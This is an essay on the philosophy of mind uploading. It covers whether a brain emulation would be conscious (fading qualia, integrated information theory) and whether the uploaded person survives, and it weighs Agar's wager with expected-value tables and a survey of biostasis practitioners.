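People who fear replacement have at least as much at stake in whether uploads would be conscious. A planet of conscious uploads would still have joys and headaches, whether or not the uploads were the people they remembered being. If uploads are not conscious, the planet would look the same from outside, with machines that go to work, quarrel with their brothers and write poems, but nothing there would experience anything.

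### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an upload would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Like Moravec's surgeon, Chalmers replaces a brain bit by bit, but he does it to test the view that silicon can't be conscious. He assumes that the view is true and looks at what follows:

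1. A silicon system, Robot, is a functional isomorph of a conscious person, so it has the same functional organization down to the level of neurons, but it feels nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into a copy of Robot by swapping one neuron at a time for a chip that does the same job.
3. Since each chip does the same job, the person behaves and thinks throughout just as they would have without the surgery.
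4. Over the series of swaps, experience must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If Robot feels nothing, it can't remain.
5. Sudden loss and fading are both too implausible to accept.
6. So Robot is conscious after all.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take a person from vividly experiencing a basketball game, in Chalmers's example, to experiencing nothing. Switching between that neuron and its chip would turn the person's experience on and off. If the neuron were replaced a few molecules at a time, swapping just a few would end the experience. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. Small causes have large effects in chaotic systems, but those systems also pass through the values in between, so experience would fade rather than vanish suddenly.

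To rule out fading, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway through the surgery. At a game, Joe shouts about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe is awake, sane and paying attention, but he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out. Chalmers grants that some patients who have gone blind insist they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as it did before the surgery.

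The philosopher John Searle imagined a more frightening kind of fading, in which the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be having these desperate thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are having them.

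Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof, so someone who finds Joe believable can reject it. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) relays the philosopher Ned Block's objection that something is wrong with Joe's introspection. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only if he judges health by function, and whether function is enough is the point in dispute. A sceptic also already thinks that Robot's judgments about its own experience are worthless. Since chips do half of Joe's introspecting, the sceptic has little reason to think his judgments are much better.

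Mogensen's own solution is to deny that experience must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. The swaps preserve the pattern, but they make it less and less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. No single swap turns it into something else, just as removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Halfway through, there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the full, vivid experience, and he definitely doesn't have a dimmer one, so his experience neither fades nor vanishes suddenly. This lets people who already hold a biological theory of consciousness keep it without having to believe that Joe is deluded, but it doesn't give anyone else much reason to adopt one.

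### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth*, denies that the swaps could preserve function. He gave it as a talk at the Medical University of Vienna on 26 February 2026, and it also appeared in Flux as *The myth of mind uploading*. He compares the argument with the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, in which a ship's planks are replaced one by one. A plank has one fixed job that a new plank can take over, but a neuron grows, repairs itself, responds to hormones and neighbouring cells, and behaves differently depending on its history. The replacement argument assumes that only the spikes a neuron sends to other neurons matter to the mind. Jaeger sees no evidence for this, and he thinks nobody could know whether a chip had captured everything relevant.

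Jaeger also thinks that no chip could capture everything a cell might do, because cells make themselves. Enzymes string amino acids into chains, and the chains fold into working proteins only in the right chemical surroundings. Some of those proteins sit in the cell's membrane and maintain those surroundings. In a computer, someone else builds the hardware and sets the rules, and the software can't rebuild the machine it runs on. Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, Jaeger concludes that a simulation may reproduce much of a cell's behaviour but will always leave out some of its possible futures. He does allow that minds may exist with chemistries very different from ours.

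Chalmers replied to this kind of objection in 1995. If silicon can't do what neurons do, then no silicon system has a brain's functional organization, but it could still be true that any system with that organization would be conscious. This defends the principle but doesn't help Anna, who needs a silicon system with that organization to exist. Mogensen notes that two other philosophers, Cao and Godfrey-Smith, have raised the possibility that no such system can exist.

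A more helpful reply for Anna is that her upload doesn't need to do everything her cells might do. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that no two physical systems match in every microscopic detail, so it's unreasonable to require an exact match. The copy has to preserve, within some tolerance, the organization that matters for experience. If small chemical differences turn out to change experience a lot, the model must include the chemistry. Jaeger's argument shows at most that machines lack something that cells have. To conclude that machines can't be sentient, he must also show that experience depends on what they lack, and he argues much less for this step.

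Jaeger challenges his opponents to do the swaps and prove him wrong, although earlier in the talk he calls their view untestable even in principle. The swaps would be a good test of whether chips can keep a person functioning. If the patient's speech slurred after the first million chips, Jaeger's doubts about function would look well founded. If the patient carried on as normal, that would suggest chips can do the work of neurons, but we would still not know whether the patient felt anything.

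### Whether experience needs a living body

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, accept that a machine could copy a person's behaviour perfectly, but deny that it would feel anything. They hold that experience is fundamental to nature, and that a conscious subject is a part of nature that keeps itself distinct from the rest, as a whirlpool does in the sea. It does this through metabolism, constantly producing and repairing its own body. A program has no metabolism, and they argue that it also has no natural boundary, because nothing determines whether it ends at the chip, the data centre or the power grid. They therefore call uploading incoherent. A machine that built its own components from raw matter might qualify as a subject, but they would count it as a new form of life.

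They use "social zombie" for an AI that takes the place of a conscious partner in people's lives but is not conscious itself. They worry that people, who have a limited amount of care to give, will give it to machines and neglect the living. An upload of Anna would be an especially persuasive social zombie because it would inherit her friends.

Bekkers and Ciaunica also argue that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated kidney is a filter for blood. Kanai and Ma reply, much as Chalmers did about the simulated rainstorm, that experience may depend only on how a system's parts affect one another. They prove that if it does, any system that really has the same organization has the same experience, even if outsiders call it a simulation. They admit that this follows almost at once from their definitions, but the definitions are useful because they are demanding. A film of Anna's brain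 doesn't meet them because changing one frame wouldn't change the next. A file containing her connectome doesn't either, because nothing happens in it. A table of her responses to every situation also fails, unless it somehow has the right inner workings. Whether a program on an ordinary computer meets the definitions is an open question.

Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must name what it lacks. Bekkers and Ciaunica deny it on the grounds that a simulation doesn't maintain itself. But they think this matters because of their view of what reality is ultimately made of, which functionalists don't share.

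One response to the replacement argument, in which chips gradually replace a patient's neurons, is that experience would fade. On this view, the patient's thoughts would feel more and more mechanical and foreign, until only a talking automaton was left. Proponents cite artificial limbs as a partial analogy. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one person described using a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body." The analogy is weak because that person noticed the foreignness and reported it, whereas a patient whose chips did everything the old neurons did would never mention it.

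In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) argues that an exact functional copy of a person's brain might feel what that person feels, something different or nothing, and that philosophy alone can't tell us which. He doesn't rule out consciousness even in Block's example, in which the population of China follows instructions so as to imitate the workings of one brain, since nobody has tried it. To show that function might not determine experience, he borrows from Jorge Luis Borges and Arthur Danto the idea that two indistinguishable works of art can mean different things. But a work gets its meaning partly from who made it and when, whereas the painfulness of a headache doesn't obviously depend on anything outside the head.

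Chalmers's second thought experiment is meant to answer the suggestion that a copy might have different experiences. Suppose Anna sees red where her silicon copy sees blue. Somewhere in the series between them, there must be two stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons take Anna to the first of these stages, then install the silicon version of that tenth as a spare circuit, with a switch. Each flip changes the colour she sees when she looks at an apple, but she never notices, because her brain processes everything the same way in both positions. Chalmers finds this absurd, but Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that introspection could easily miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals either way. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the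 fading argument the stronger of the two.

### Integrated information theory and ordinary computers

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its physical parts, as a whole, constrain one another's past and future states beyond what the parts do separately. Φ (phi) measures this degree. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply the theory to a computer that simulates a human brain in full biophysical detail. Each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, so they suspect that the computer would amount to many tiny separate systems, each with very low Φ. On this theory, the simulated neurons don't add to the computer's Φ, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer.

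*Only what exists can cause* (2022) compares a small system called PQRS with a much larger computer that simulates it. PQRS forms a single whole with some integrated information. The computer does everything PQRS does, but as a whole it has no integrated information. Small parts of the computer do have some, in a structure that would be the same if it were simulating something else. By this reasoning, a computer running Anna's upload would experience almost nothing, much like one running a payroll. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) adds that two systems can pass through the same overall states and still differ in integrated information. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies the same conclusion to artificial general intelligence on digital computers, which might do anything a conscious human does without experiencing anything similar.

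*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts, however, that under the theory a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were very like a natural brain's. An upload's consciousness would therefore depend on its hardware. Anna's emulation might be conscious on chips physically connected as her neurons were, but it would not be on a rented server. She could lose consciousness in a routine hardware migration without her friends ever knowing.

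Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses the replacement argument against integrated information theory. In his version, tiny robots in the brain pass each neuron's signals to an outside computer, so the physical feedback loops disappear along with the neurons. Φ falls and, if the theory is right, experience fades. The patient is Tononi, who doesn't know about the procedure. "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. When he sees a scan of his own head, he can disbelieve it, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up his view that a digital brain would not be conscious. Shanahan expects him to give up the view, because Tononi and Koch say their own consciousness is the one thing they can't doubt.

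The real Tononi would have to say that his twin is mistaken. But the same sequence of causes leads both men to say that they are conscious, and Φ plays no part in it, since neither has measured his own. This makes it hard for Tononi to explain why his certainty is better justified than his twin's, though it doesn't show that the theory is false.

Functionalists also question how the theory calculates Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats a question Chalmers asked in a tweet: if the theory considers every way of dividing up a system and keeps the one with the highest Φ, why can't an ordinary computer score above zero on one of them? Kanai and Ma add that treating transistors as the basic units is a choice made by an outside observer. They also point to the theory's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that rule, a simulation might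 have experience at its own coarser level, whatever happens among the transistors. They don't claim that the rule is wrong, but the conclusion about uploads depends on it.

### Why an upload's own word cannot settle it

Asking Anna's upload whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) recounts an argument from Minsky that a simulated brain would say it was conscious, and that we would have no reason to think it was lying. But the upload could be wrong without lying, because it copies the processes that led Anna to say "I'm conscious" and so will say the same whether or not it has any experience.

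Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the upload is conscious. A faithful copy of Anna will almost certainly say it is conscious whether or not it is, so when it does, you should still think the chance is about 50%. If it said it wasn't conscious, you would mainly learn that the copying had gone wrong, because Anna would have said she was. We trust other people when they say they are conscious partly because they are built like us. The upload is not, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters to consciousness.

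Uploading someone and then bringing them back wouldn't show whether the emulation was conscious. Shanahan imagines making Tononi's brain digital, torturing him, and then restoring his biological neurons with all the changes they would have undergone. Tononi would remember agony whether or not anyone had felt it. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before he returns, and bets that even the most committed believer in Tononi's theory would refuse. I expect so too, but refusing is consistent with believing the theory, because someone who was 90% sure of it would still be accepting a one-in-ten chance of real torture.

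Bekkers and Ciaunica say that a patient whose whole brain is silicon, and who behaves and reports exactly as before, would count against their view. But they also hold that a machine can mimic a person perfectly, and a perfect mimic would report no change, so such a patient would be consistent with their view. Chalmers makes the opposite mistake when he treats a report that his critics also predict as evidence for his view. He predicts that a subject of his switch experiment would report a constant red, and says this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously.

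Tononi and Koch propose testing theories on people first and then extrapolating. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response. In conscious people, the response is widespread and complex. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. As of 2014, an index of this complexity had fallen with loss of consciousness in every individual tested. This is evidence that integration matters in human brains. But anaesthetics change the brain's chemistry, functioning and physical integration together, so the result also fits biological and functionalist theories. An upload would separate these factors, but its reports about its own experience would no longer be informative.

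Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel have formalized a related problem. If a theory predicts experience from a system's inner structure, while scientists infer it from the system's reports, then one can change the structure without changing the reports. The theory's prediction will then no longer match what scientists infer. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) proves that no such change is possible for a broad class of functionalist theories. This defends functionalism against one objection but doesn't show that it is true.

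Experiments with small neural implants could still narrow the dispute by showing which properties of neurons a replacement must reproduce. If a patient with an artificial patch of visual cortex said colours had dimmed, engineers would know the patch was leaving something out. If the patient noticed no change, that would prove no more than it does with Moravec's button.

Most people will probably decide whether an emulated brain is conscious without waiting for a theory of consciousness. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious, and that doubting it will come to seem like doubting the consciousness of another ethnic group. He is probably right about what people will believe, but they would believe it even if it were false. If consciousness does need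 living tissue, each patient who seemed happy would encourage others to follow, and consciousness could disappear from the world without anyone reporting that something was wrong.

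## Whether the person who is uploaded survives

If Anna's upload is faithful and conscious, the person who wakes up in the computer remembers her grandmother's kitchen and really is delighted. Before the procedure, Anna wants to know whether that person will be her. She might instead die on the table, and the person in the computer would be someone new who has her memories, loves her friends and wrongly believes she survived. Nobody could feel the difference afterwards, because the person in the computer would be just as delighted either way.

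### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

Chalmers gives one argument for each answer and uses himself as the patient.

The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that does no harm. A clinic scans Dave's brain and starts the upload, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends. Most people would say he has a right to them because he is Dave, and that DigiDave, whatever rights he may have, is a copy. If the clinic instead destroys the brain as it scans, DigiDave is still exactly the same program. If he wasn't Dave while BioDave was alive, it's hard to see how BioDave's death could turn him into Dave, so on this argument destructive uploading kills the patient.

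An optimist has to give up one of the two premises. One option is to hold that destroying the brain does make a difference. On the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely continuous with them, so Dave is BioDave if BioDave exists and DigiDave otherwise. The drawback is that whether the program is Dave or a copy depends on events outside the computer, such as whether a technician remembers to destroy the brain.

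The other way is to insist that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave surely has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they must be the same person as each other, even though by evening one has eaten dinner and the other hasn't.

The optimistic argument starts with a slow replacement. Each month, surgeons swap 1% of Dave's brain for a circuit that does the same job, and after 100 months none of the original brain is left. If one of these steps killed him, the surgeons could divide it into smaller steps, down to single neurons, and the loss of one neuron would have to be fatal. But people lose neurons all the time and survive, so Dave survives each step, and therefore all of them. The surgeons could then do the same replacement faster, over hours, minutes or seconds, and no particular speed seems to be the one at which it would start to kill him. At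 the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading, so the argument concludes that Dave would survive that too.

Chalmers also thinks a single unbroken stream of consciousness belongs to a single person. If the neuron-replacement argument about consciousness is right, Dave stays conscious throughout, so on this view he would be the same person at the end.

A pessimist can object to two steps in this argument. The first is the slow replacement. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and Dave is a little less present each month until he is gone. Chalmers answers that, if so, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us all. The second is the move from slow replacement to fast. Most people would say that the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its last plank is replaced, but that a ship built from scratch to the same plan is a new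 one. Perhaps a person likewise has to pass through the half-replaced stages to survive. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply.

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) uses Lego to argue against the claim that a person would survive the gradual replacement of their brain with artificial circuits. He could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but he obviously couldn't survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. So surviving the first replacement is no evidence that a person would survive the ninetieth. Unlike Lego bricks, the circuits would work as the brain tissue did, but that helps only if working in the same way is enough to keep a person in existence, which is what the gradual replacement argument was supposed to prove.

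Weir is right that small steps alone prove nothing, but the comparison with bricks is a weaker objection than it seems. As the bricks accumulate, the patient clearly loses speech, then memory, then consciousness, whereas the circuits are assumed to cause none of these losses. A pessimist therefore has to name something else that Dave has lost, and the obvious candidate is his living tissue. People who hold the biological view will think this loss settles the matter, while those who hold the psychological view will think it unimportant.

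Two of Chalmers's supporting points are weaker. He expects people to accept gradual uploading as survival once it is familiar, just as he expects them to accept that uploads are conscious. But Weir points out that friends and relatives would also accept an indistinguishable replica. Chalmers's other point is that the stream of consciousness would be unbroken. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that there could be experience at every moment even if the early moments belonged to Dave and the later ones to someone new. If "unbroken" means that all the experiences belong to one person, the argument already assumes that Dave survives.

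Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. He would happily accept gradual uploading if the alternative was life in an ever slower biological body.

### Whether "pattern" is another word for the soul

On Moravec's view, Dave is a pattern that can move from the brain to the machine. Gubrud objects that this tacitly assumes a soul. Physically, he says, a machine measures one object and then arranges a second object to match it, which is copying. To claim that Dave moves, a believer has to add something that leaves the brain and arrives in the computer. Gubrud argues that "pattern", "process", "information" and "essence" all fill this role, and that nobody would find them convincing without the old idea of a soul that can leave its body. He says information does not exist apart from some physical thing that carries it, so it can't travel by itself.

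He is equally unconvinced that Moravec's patient survives just because the patient feels no change. If a bomb destroyed someone's brain faster than neurons can signal, that person wouldn't notice anything either.

Gubrud wrote this in 2010, just before the philosopher Patrick Hopkins made a similar argument in a talk at a transhumanist conference at Harvard. Hopkins is harder to dismiss as an enemy of the movement, since he is a transhumanist and told Gubrud he "would love to be uploaded." In his abstract, Hopkins argues that uploading will not preserve personal identity, and that its defenders, who call themselves materialists, treat the mind as the functional equivalent of a soul.

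The reply came within weeks from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank friendly to transhumanism. Torres (2010), in *Why “Why Transhumanism Won’t Work” Won’t Work*, asks readers to picture a letter H made of red dots, which are then replaced with blue ones in the same arrangement. The H is still there, though nothing nonphysical has moved from the old dots to the new. The H depends entirely on the dots but not on their colour, and a mind may depend on neurons in the same way. Torres also accuses Gubrud of confusing two questions, whether the upload has a mind and whether it is the same person. Torres answers yes to the first and no to the second. He thinks his own upload would be conscious but would not be him, because a person also needs continuity in space and time.

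Gubrud replied in the comments that the dots form an H only for a reader who recognises the letter, and asked who does the reading when the dots are neurons. This isn't a strong objection, because a brain's organization has effects whether or not anyone looks at it. He also asked a better question. If the pattern is the person, and a clinic makes several copies, which one does the person continue as?

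A letter can be duplicated, as an upload could be. If an H is printed twice, both marks are equally H, because "the same letter" means the same kind of mark, and a kind can have many examples. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, concludes that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like one paperback. A person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. Goldwater also notes that the leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is a particular thing.

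So Torres is right that one can believe in patterns without believing in souls or anything else supernatural. But a soul would help the optimist in a way that a pattern can't, because there is only one of it and it could go to only one place. Gubrud's own alternative has this advantage too. He says that each of us is one body leading one life from birth to death, and that there is no deeper fact about identity. This is close to the biological view, and it implies that a copy is never the original, however good it is.

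People without religious belief may still want from uploading roughly what others want from heaven. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that people who did not believe in an afterlife approved of mind uploading more than people who were certain there is one. But the study measured moral approval, and even if people hope uploading will work because they want a substitute for heaven, that motive is not evidence that it won't.

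### Two copies, an early copy and a slow replacement

The theories differ most when there is more than one candidate. Here are three ways Anna's uploading might go. In the first, the clinic destroys her brain and starts two identical uploads at the same moment. In the second, it scans her harmlessly on Monday and starts the upload that evening, and she dies of a heart attack on Friday. In the third, surgeons replace her neurons one by one over ten years.

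| View of identity | Two uploads at once | Upload on Monday, death on Friday | Slow replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Anna dies | Anna dies on Friday | Anna dies somewhere along the way |
| Psychological, with no branching | Neither upload is Anna | Strictly, Anna ends on Monday | Anna survives |
| Closest continuer | A tie, so neither is Anna | Anna dies on Friday | Anna survives |
| Branching | Both continue Anna | One continuation dies, one lives | Anna survives |
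| Soul or other further fact | At most one is Anna, and nobody can tell which | Anna most likely dies on Friday | Nobody can tell |

The second row follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work dominates the subject. He held that a future person is you if their mental life continues yours through a chain of causes and no one else's does. He added the second condition because the two uploads are distinct from each other, so they can't both be Anna, and neither has the better claim. Oddly, this means Anna survives if the clinic starts one upload but ceases to exist if it starts two.

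The Monday upload is an even odder case. Two streams of mental life continue Anna's from that evening on, so on a strict reading she stopped existing while she was putting on her coat. A defender could reply that the upload doesn't count as a rival because it doesn't continue her in the right way, but then destructive uploading won't save anyone either.

On the philosopher David Lewis's account, two people were present in Anna all along, sharing a body and a past, and each survives in one of the computers. This implies that any number of people may share your body now, if some future event will separate them. Parfit pointed out a further problem. If the clinic wipes the second computer a day later, one of the two people dies, although somebody whose mental life continues theirs is still running on the first computer. So even on Lewis's theory, a person can have a continuation without being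 alive, and Lewis conceded this.

On the branching view, which Michael Cerullo defended in 2015, both uploads are equally continuations of Anna. The view is attractive because it fits how both uploads would feel, and neither would have to regard the other as the real one. Its critics, whom Weir finds persuasive, object that if each upload is identical to Anna, they must be identical to each other, so anything true of one must be true of the other, which is false once one learns Portuguese and the other doesn't. A supporter can say that "continue" means something looser than "be identical to". Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the argument from BioDave is to take this view and treat the scan as a fission, like an amoeba's, in which Dave survives as both. He admits that this leaves an awkward question about whether DigiDave owns half the house.

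The branching view also gives Anna less comfort on Thursday than it seemed to on Monday. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, explain that supporters disagree about what happens when a branch ends. Some hold that each branch becomes a separate person straight away, so ending it is a death. Others think that a person consists mainly of memories, so losing a branch may be acceptable as long as the memories survive elsewhere. If the first group is right, the Anna in hospital on Thursday is about to die, and the fact that her Monday self also continued in a computer changes her experience no more than having a twin would.

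This matters for backups, which Kurzweil hopes will eliminate most causes of death. A backup that is already running when the original dies is a second person, or at least a second branch. A backup started only after the death is a better prospect, because it has no living rival. A closest-continuer theorist could call that survival with amnesia for the days since the scan. On this theory, whether a scan saves Anna could therefore depend only on when someone starts running it.

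Slow replacement is the strongest case for survival because it never produces a second candidate for being Anna. Every view in the table that relies on psychological continuity implies that she survives. On the biological view she still does not, and someone who believes in souls cannot check whether Anna's soul has stayed with the circuits.

### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit responded that if each upload alone would be as good as ordinary survival, getting both could not be as bad as death. He asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that Anna should care about whether someone will carry on her mental life, not whether that someone is strictly her.

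This depends on Parfit's view, which most people find hard to believe, that persons are like nations. Once you know what happened to England's people, land, laws and language after 1066, there is nothing left to discover about whether it was the same nation as before, only a choice about how to use the word. But if surgeons were about to replace half your brain with silicon, you would want to know whether the person who woke up would be you, and it seems there must be a yes-or-no answer, even if nobody can find it. This intuition seems to require something like an indivisible soul, which Parfit didn't believe existed.

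Weir turns this into a dilemma for transhumanists and calls their reasoning "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch." They say people should want to upload because death is a terrible loss that uploading would let them escape. That makes sense if survival is the deep, all-or-nothing matter it seems to be. But when asked why the upload would be the same person, transhumanists reply that a person is only a pattern of memories and dispositions, and according to Parfit, survival isn't so important on that view.

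He considers three ways out:

- **Keep the pattern view and argue that survival matters anyway.** The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares Parfit to a lover of cubes who has never cared about six-sided solids with square faces. When she learns that this is what cubes are, she should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir answers with someone who treasures amethyst because it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it's just violet quartz, he may reasonably lose interest.
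- **Keep the intuitive view and argue that people would survive uploading.** Nobody knows how to track whatever the further fact is. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI would work it out, but Weir says more computing power wouldn't help without data on "the toing and froing of souls."
- **Give up on survival and value the continuation for its own sake.** Weir grants that this is coherent but doubts that many people want it. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles.

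He thinks that on any of these, a sensible person would choose the changes that alter them least, and so would end up far from the superhuman future that transhumanists advertise.

The dilemma undermines the advertising for uploading more than uploading itself. If the pattern view is true, Anna's waking up in bed tomorrow also consists only of the right memories and dispositions carrying on, so a faithful upload would offer her the same sort of continuation as a night's sleep. If that isn't worth wanting, neither is living through next year, and few people who accept the pattern view stop saving for retirement. But Anna loses the idea that uploading would rescue her from something dreadful. Parfit found his own death less depressing once he thought of it as the end of certain connections between experiences. If Anna can be more relaxed about whether the upload is really her, she also has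 less reason to fear dying without one.

Johnston, another critic of Parfit whom Weir discusses, accepts that it would be reasonable to care about the two uploads, but says we shouldn't draw lessons for ordinary life from such a bizarre case. That is good advice for most people, but it doesn't help someone who is planning to bring such a case about.

### Whether it is worth the risk

Philosophers show no sign of agreeing, so Anna may have to decide before they do. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that she should refuse. He models his argument on Pascal's, that it is prudent to believe in God, and calls it Searle's Wager after John Searle, who holds that computers can't think. Someone who uploads gets a longer life and a faster mind if Searle is wrong, but has found "a novel way to commit suicide" if he is right. Someone who refuses is alive either way. Agar's worry is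 mainly about consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to identity, because Anna also dies if the upload is conscious but is someone else.

Agar thinks a 20% chance that Searle is right, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. In one passage he says that any chance above zero is enough. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that nobody could live by such a rule, because too many actions might lead to death. IEET's account of Levy's paper gives the examples of crossing the road and getting the brain implants that Agar is willing to accept, which could conceivably end consciousness too. Pascal could ignore the exact odds because heaven is infinitely valuable, but nothing in Agar's wager is infinite, so the odds matter.

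In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher reports that Agar accepted this but appealed to modesty, arguing that when well-informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they're right. For example, Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it for a small sum. Danaher replies that this repeats the original wager on a different topic. The prize in Agar's example is also tiny, while the prize for uploading could be large.

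Suppose Anna would have B more good years if she stayed biological and U if she survived as an upload, and that the procedure destroys her brain. Let p be the chance that the upload is conscious and is her. Uploading then gives her an expected p × U good years, which is more than B only if p is greater than B/U.

| Anna's situation | B | U | Uploading pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with ordinary medicine | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
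| Healthy, with greatly extended biological life | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Dying, with about six months left | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

Agar has the middle row in mind. He expects that before anyone learns how to upload, medicine will start adding years to people's lives faster than those years pass, because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert it into computation. People considering uploading would then risk losing centuries of life. He concedes that a terminally ill person might rationally take that risk. Danaher adds that what matters is which treatments exist for the person choosing, rather than the order in which the technologies arrive.

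Agar's conclusion doesn't follow even from the middle row. With a 20% chance of failure, p is 80%, and Anna can expect 800 years if she uploads and 500 if she refuses. A 20% risk is too much only if the uploaded life is worth less than 1.25 times the biological one, or under 625 years in this example.

Two of Agar's arguments are reasons to count U as less than 1,000. The first is that a long healthy life with a somewhat better brain would satisfy most of the desires people have. Similarly, most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Agar also fears that a vastly enhanced mind might stop caring about the children its owner loved. How much less than 1,000 U should be depends on Anna. If she expects to enjoy her ninth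 century as much as her first, Agar has given her little reason to refuse at 80%.

Her p is probably lower than 80%, however, because several things must be true for her to survive. If she thinks there's an 80% chance that a faithful upload would be conscious and a 50% chance that a conscious one would be her, p is 40%. That's far above the threshold in the first row but below the one in the second. Any doubt about whether the scan captured her memories lowers p further.

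The sum assumes that p is the probability of surviving and that U is positive, and both assumptions can be challenged. A LessWrong thread about Agar's article, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, includes the complaint that it is confused to ask for the probability that you will "really go on". If Parfit is right, there is no hidden fact about survival to which p could refer. But Anna can then treat p as the share of her ordinary concern for her own future that she would extend to the upload, and the arithmetic stays the same. The thread also includes the writer Gwern's warning that somebody could copy an upload and torture it for subjective aeons, in which case U might be negative. McKenzie and colleagues note that this prospect is more alarming for people who think the upload would be them.

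The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. If the clinic will still be there in 30 years, Anna can live out her biological life and upload at the end, when she has almost nothing to lose. With p at 40%, uploading now gives her an expected 400 years. Waiting gives her 30 certain years and then the same expected 400, unless she dies suddenly or loses her memory first. Blackford and Broderick (2014), in *Intelligence Unbound*, mention the risk that dementia or disease could destroy too much of the brain for a scan to work. If the chance of missing the scan is above 7.5%, uploading now has the better expected result. Dementia alone might raise the chance above that level for many people. But uploading now also means risking the 30 certain years, and a cautious person could reasonably decline.

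For people who are already dying, or who are choosing what should happen to their brains after death, the wager instead favors uploading. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010), Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation imagines grandchildren who can't believe that their grandparents refused the chance to preserve their brains, and who say they died of "ignorance and superstition." If p is above zero, a scan after death offers some chance of survival without taking away any years of life, although it costs money. The argument requires far less certainty than Hayworth has, and it doesn't justify giving up any healthy years.

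### What people who preserve brains believe

Any estimate of p rests only on opinion. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. They asked each respondent whether a full emulation of their own brain, done as well as possible, would count as revival and let their experience continue.

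| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean toward yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean toward no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

Almost three-quarters leaned toward yes, but with only 22 respondents, one changed answer would move the result by almost five percentage points. The researchers had invited 46 people from their own networks and from the speakers at a biostasis conference. They acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be optimistic about it and may have financial reasons to be. Several of the researchers run or work for organizations that preserve people, and one of them, Cerullo, had already defended the branching view in print. The result is also less precise because "mostly" and "fully" share a category. Respondents who had no interest in preservation for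 themselves could answer as they imagined someone else would.

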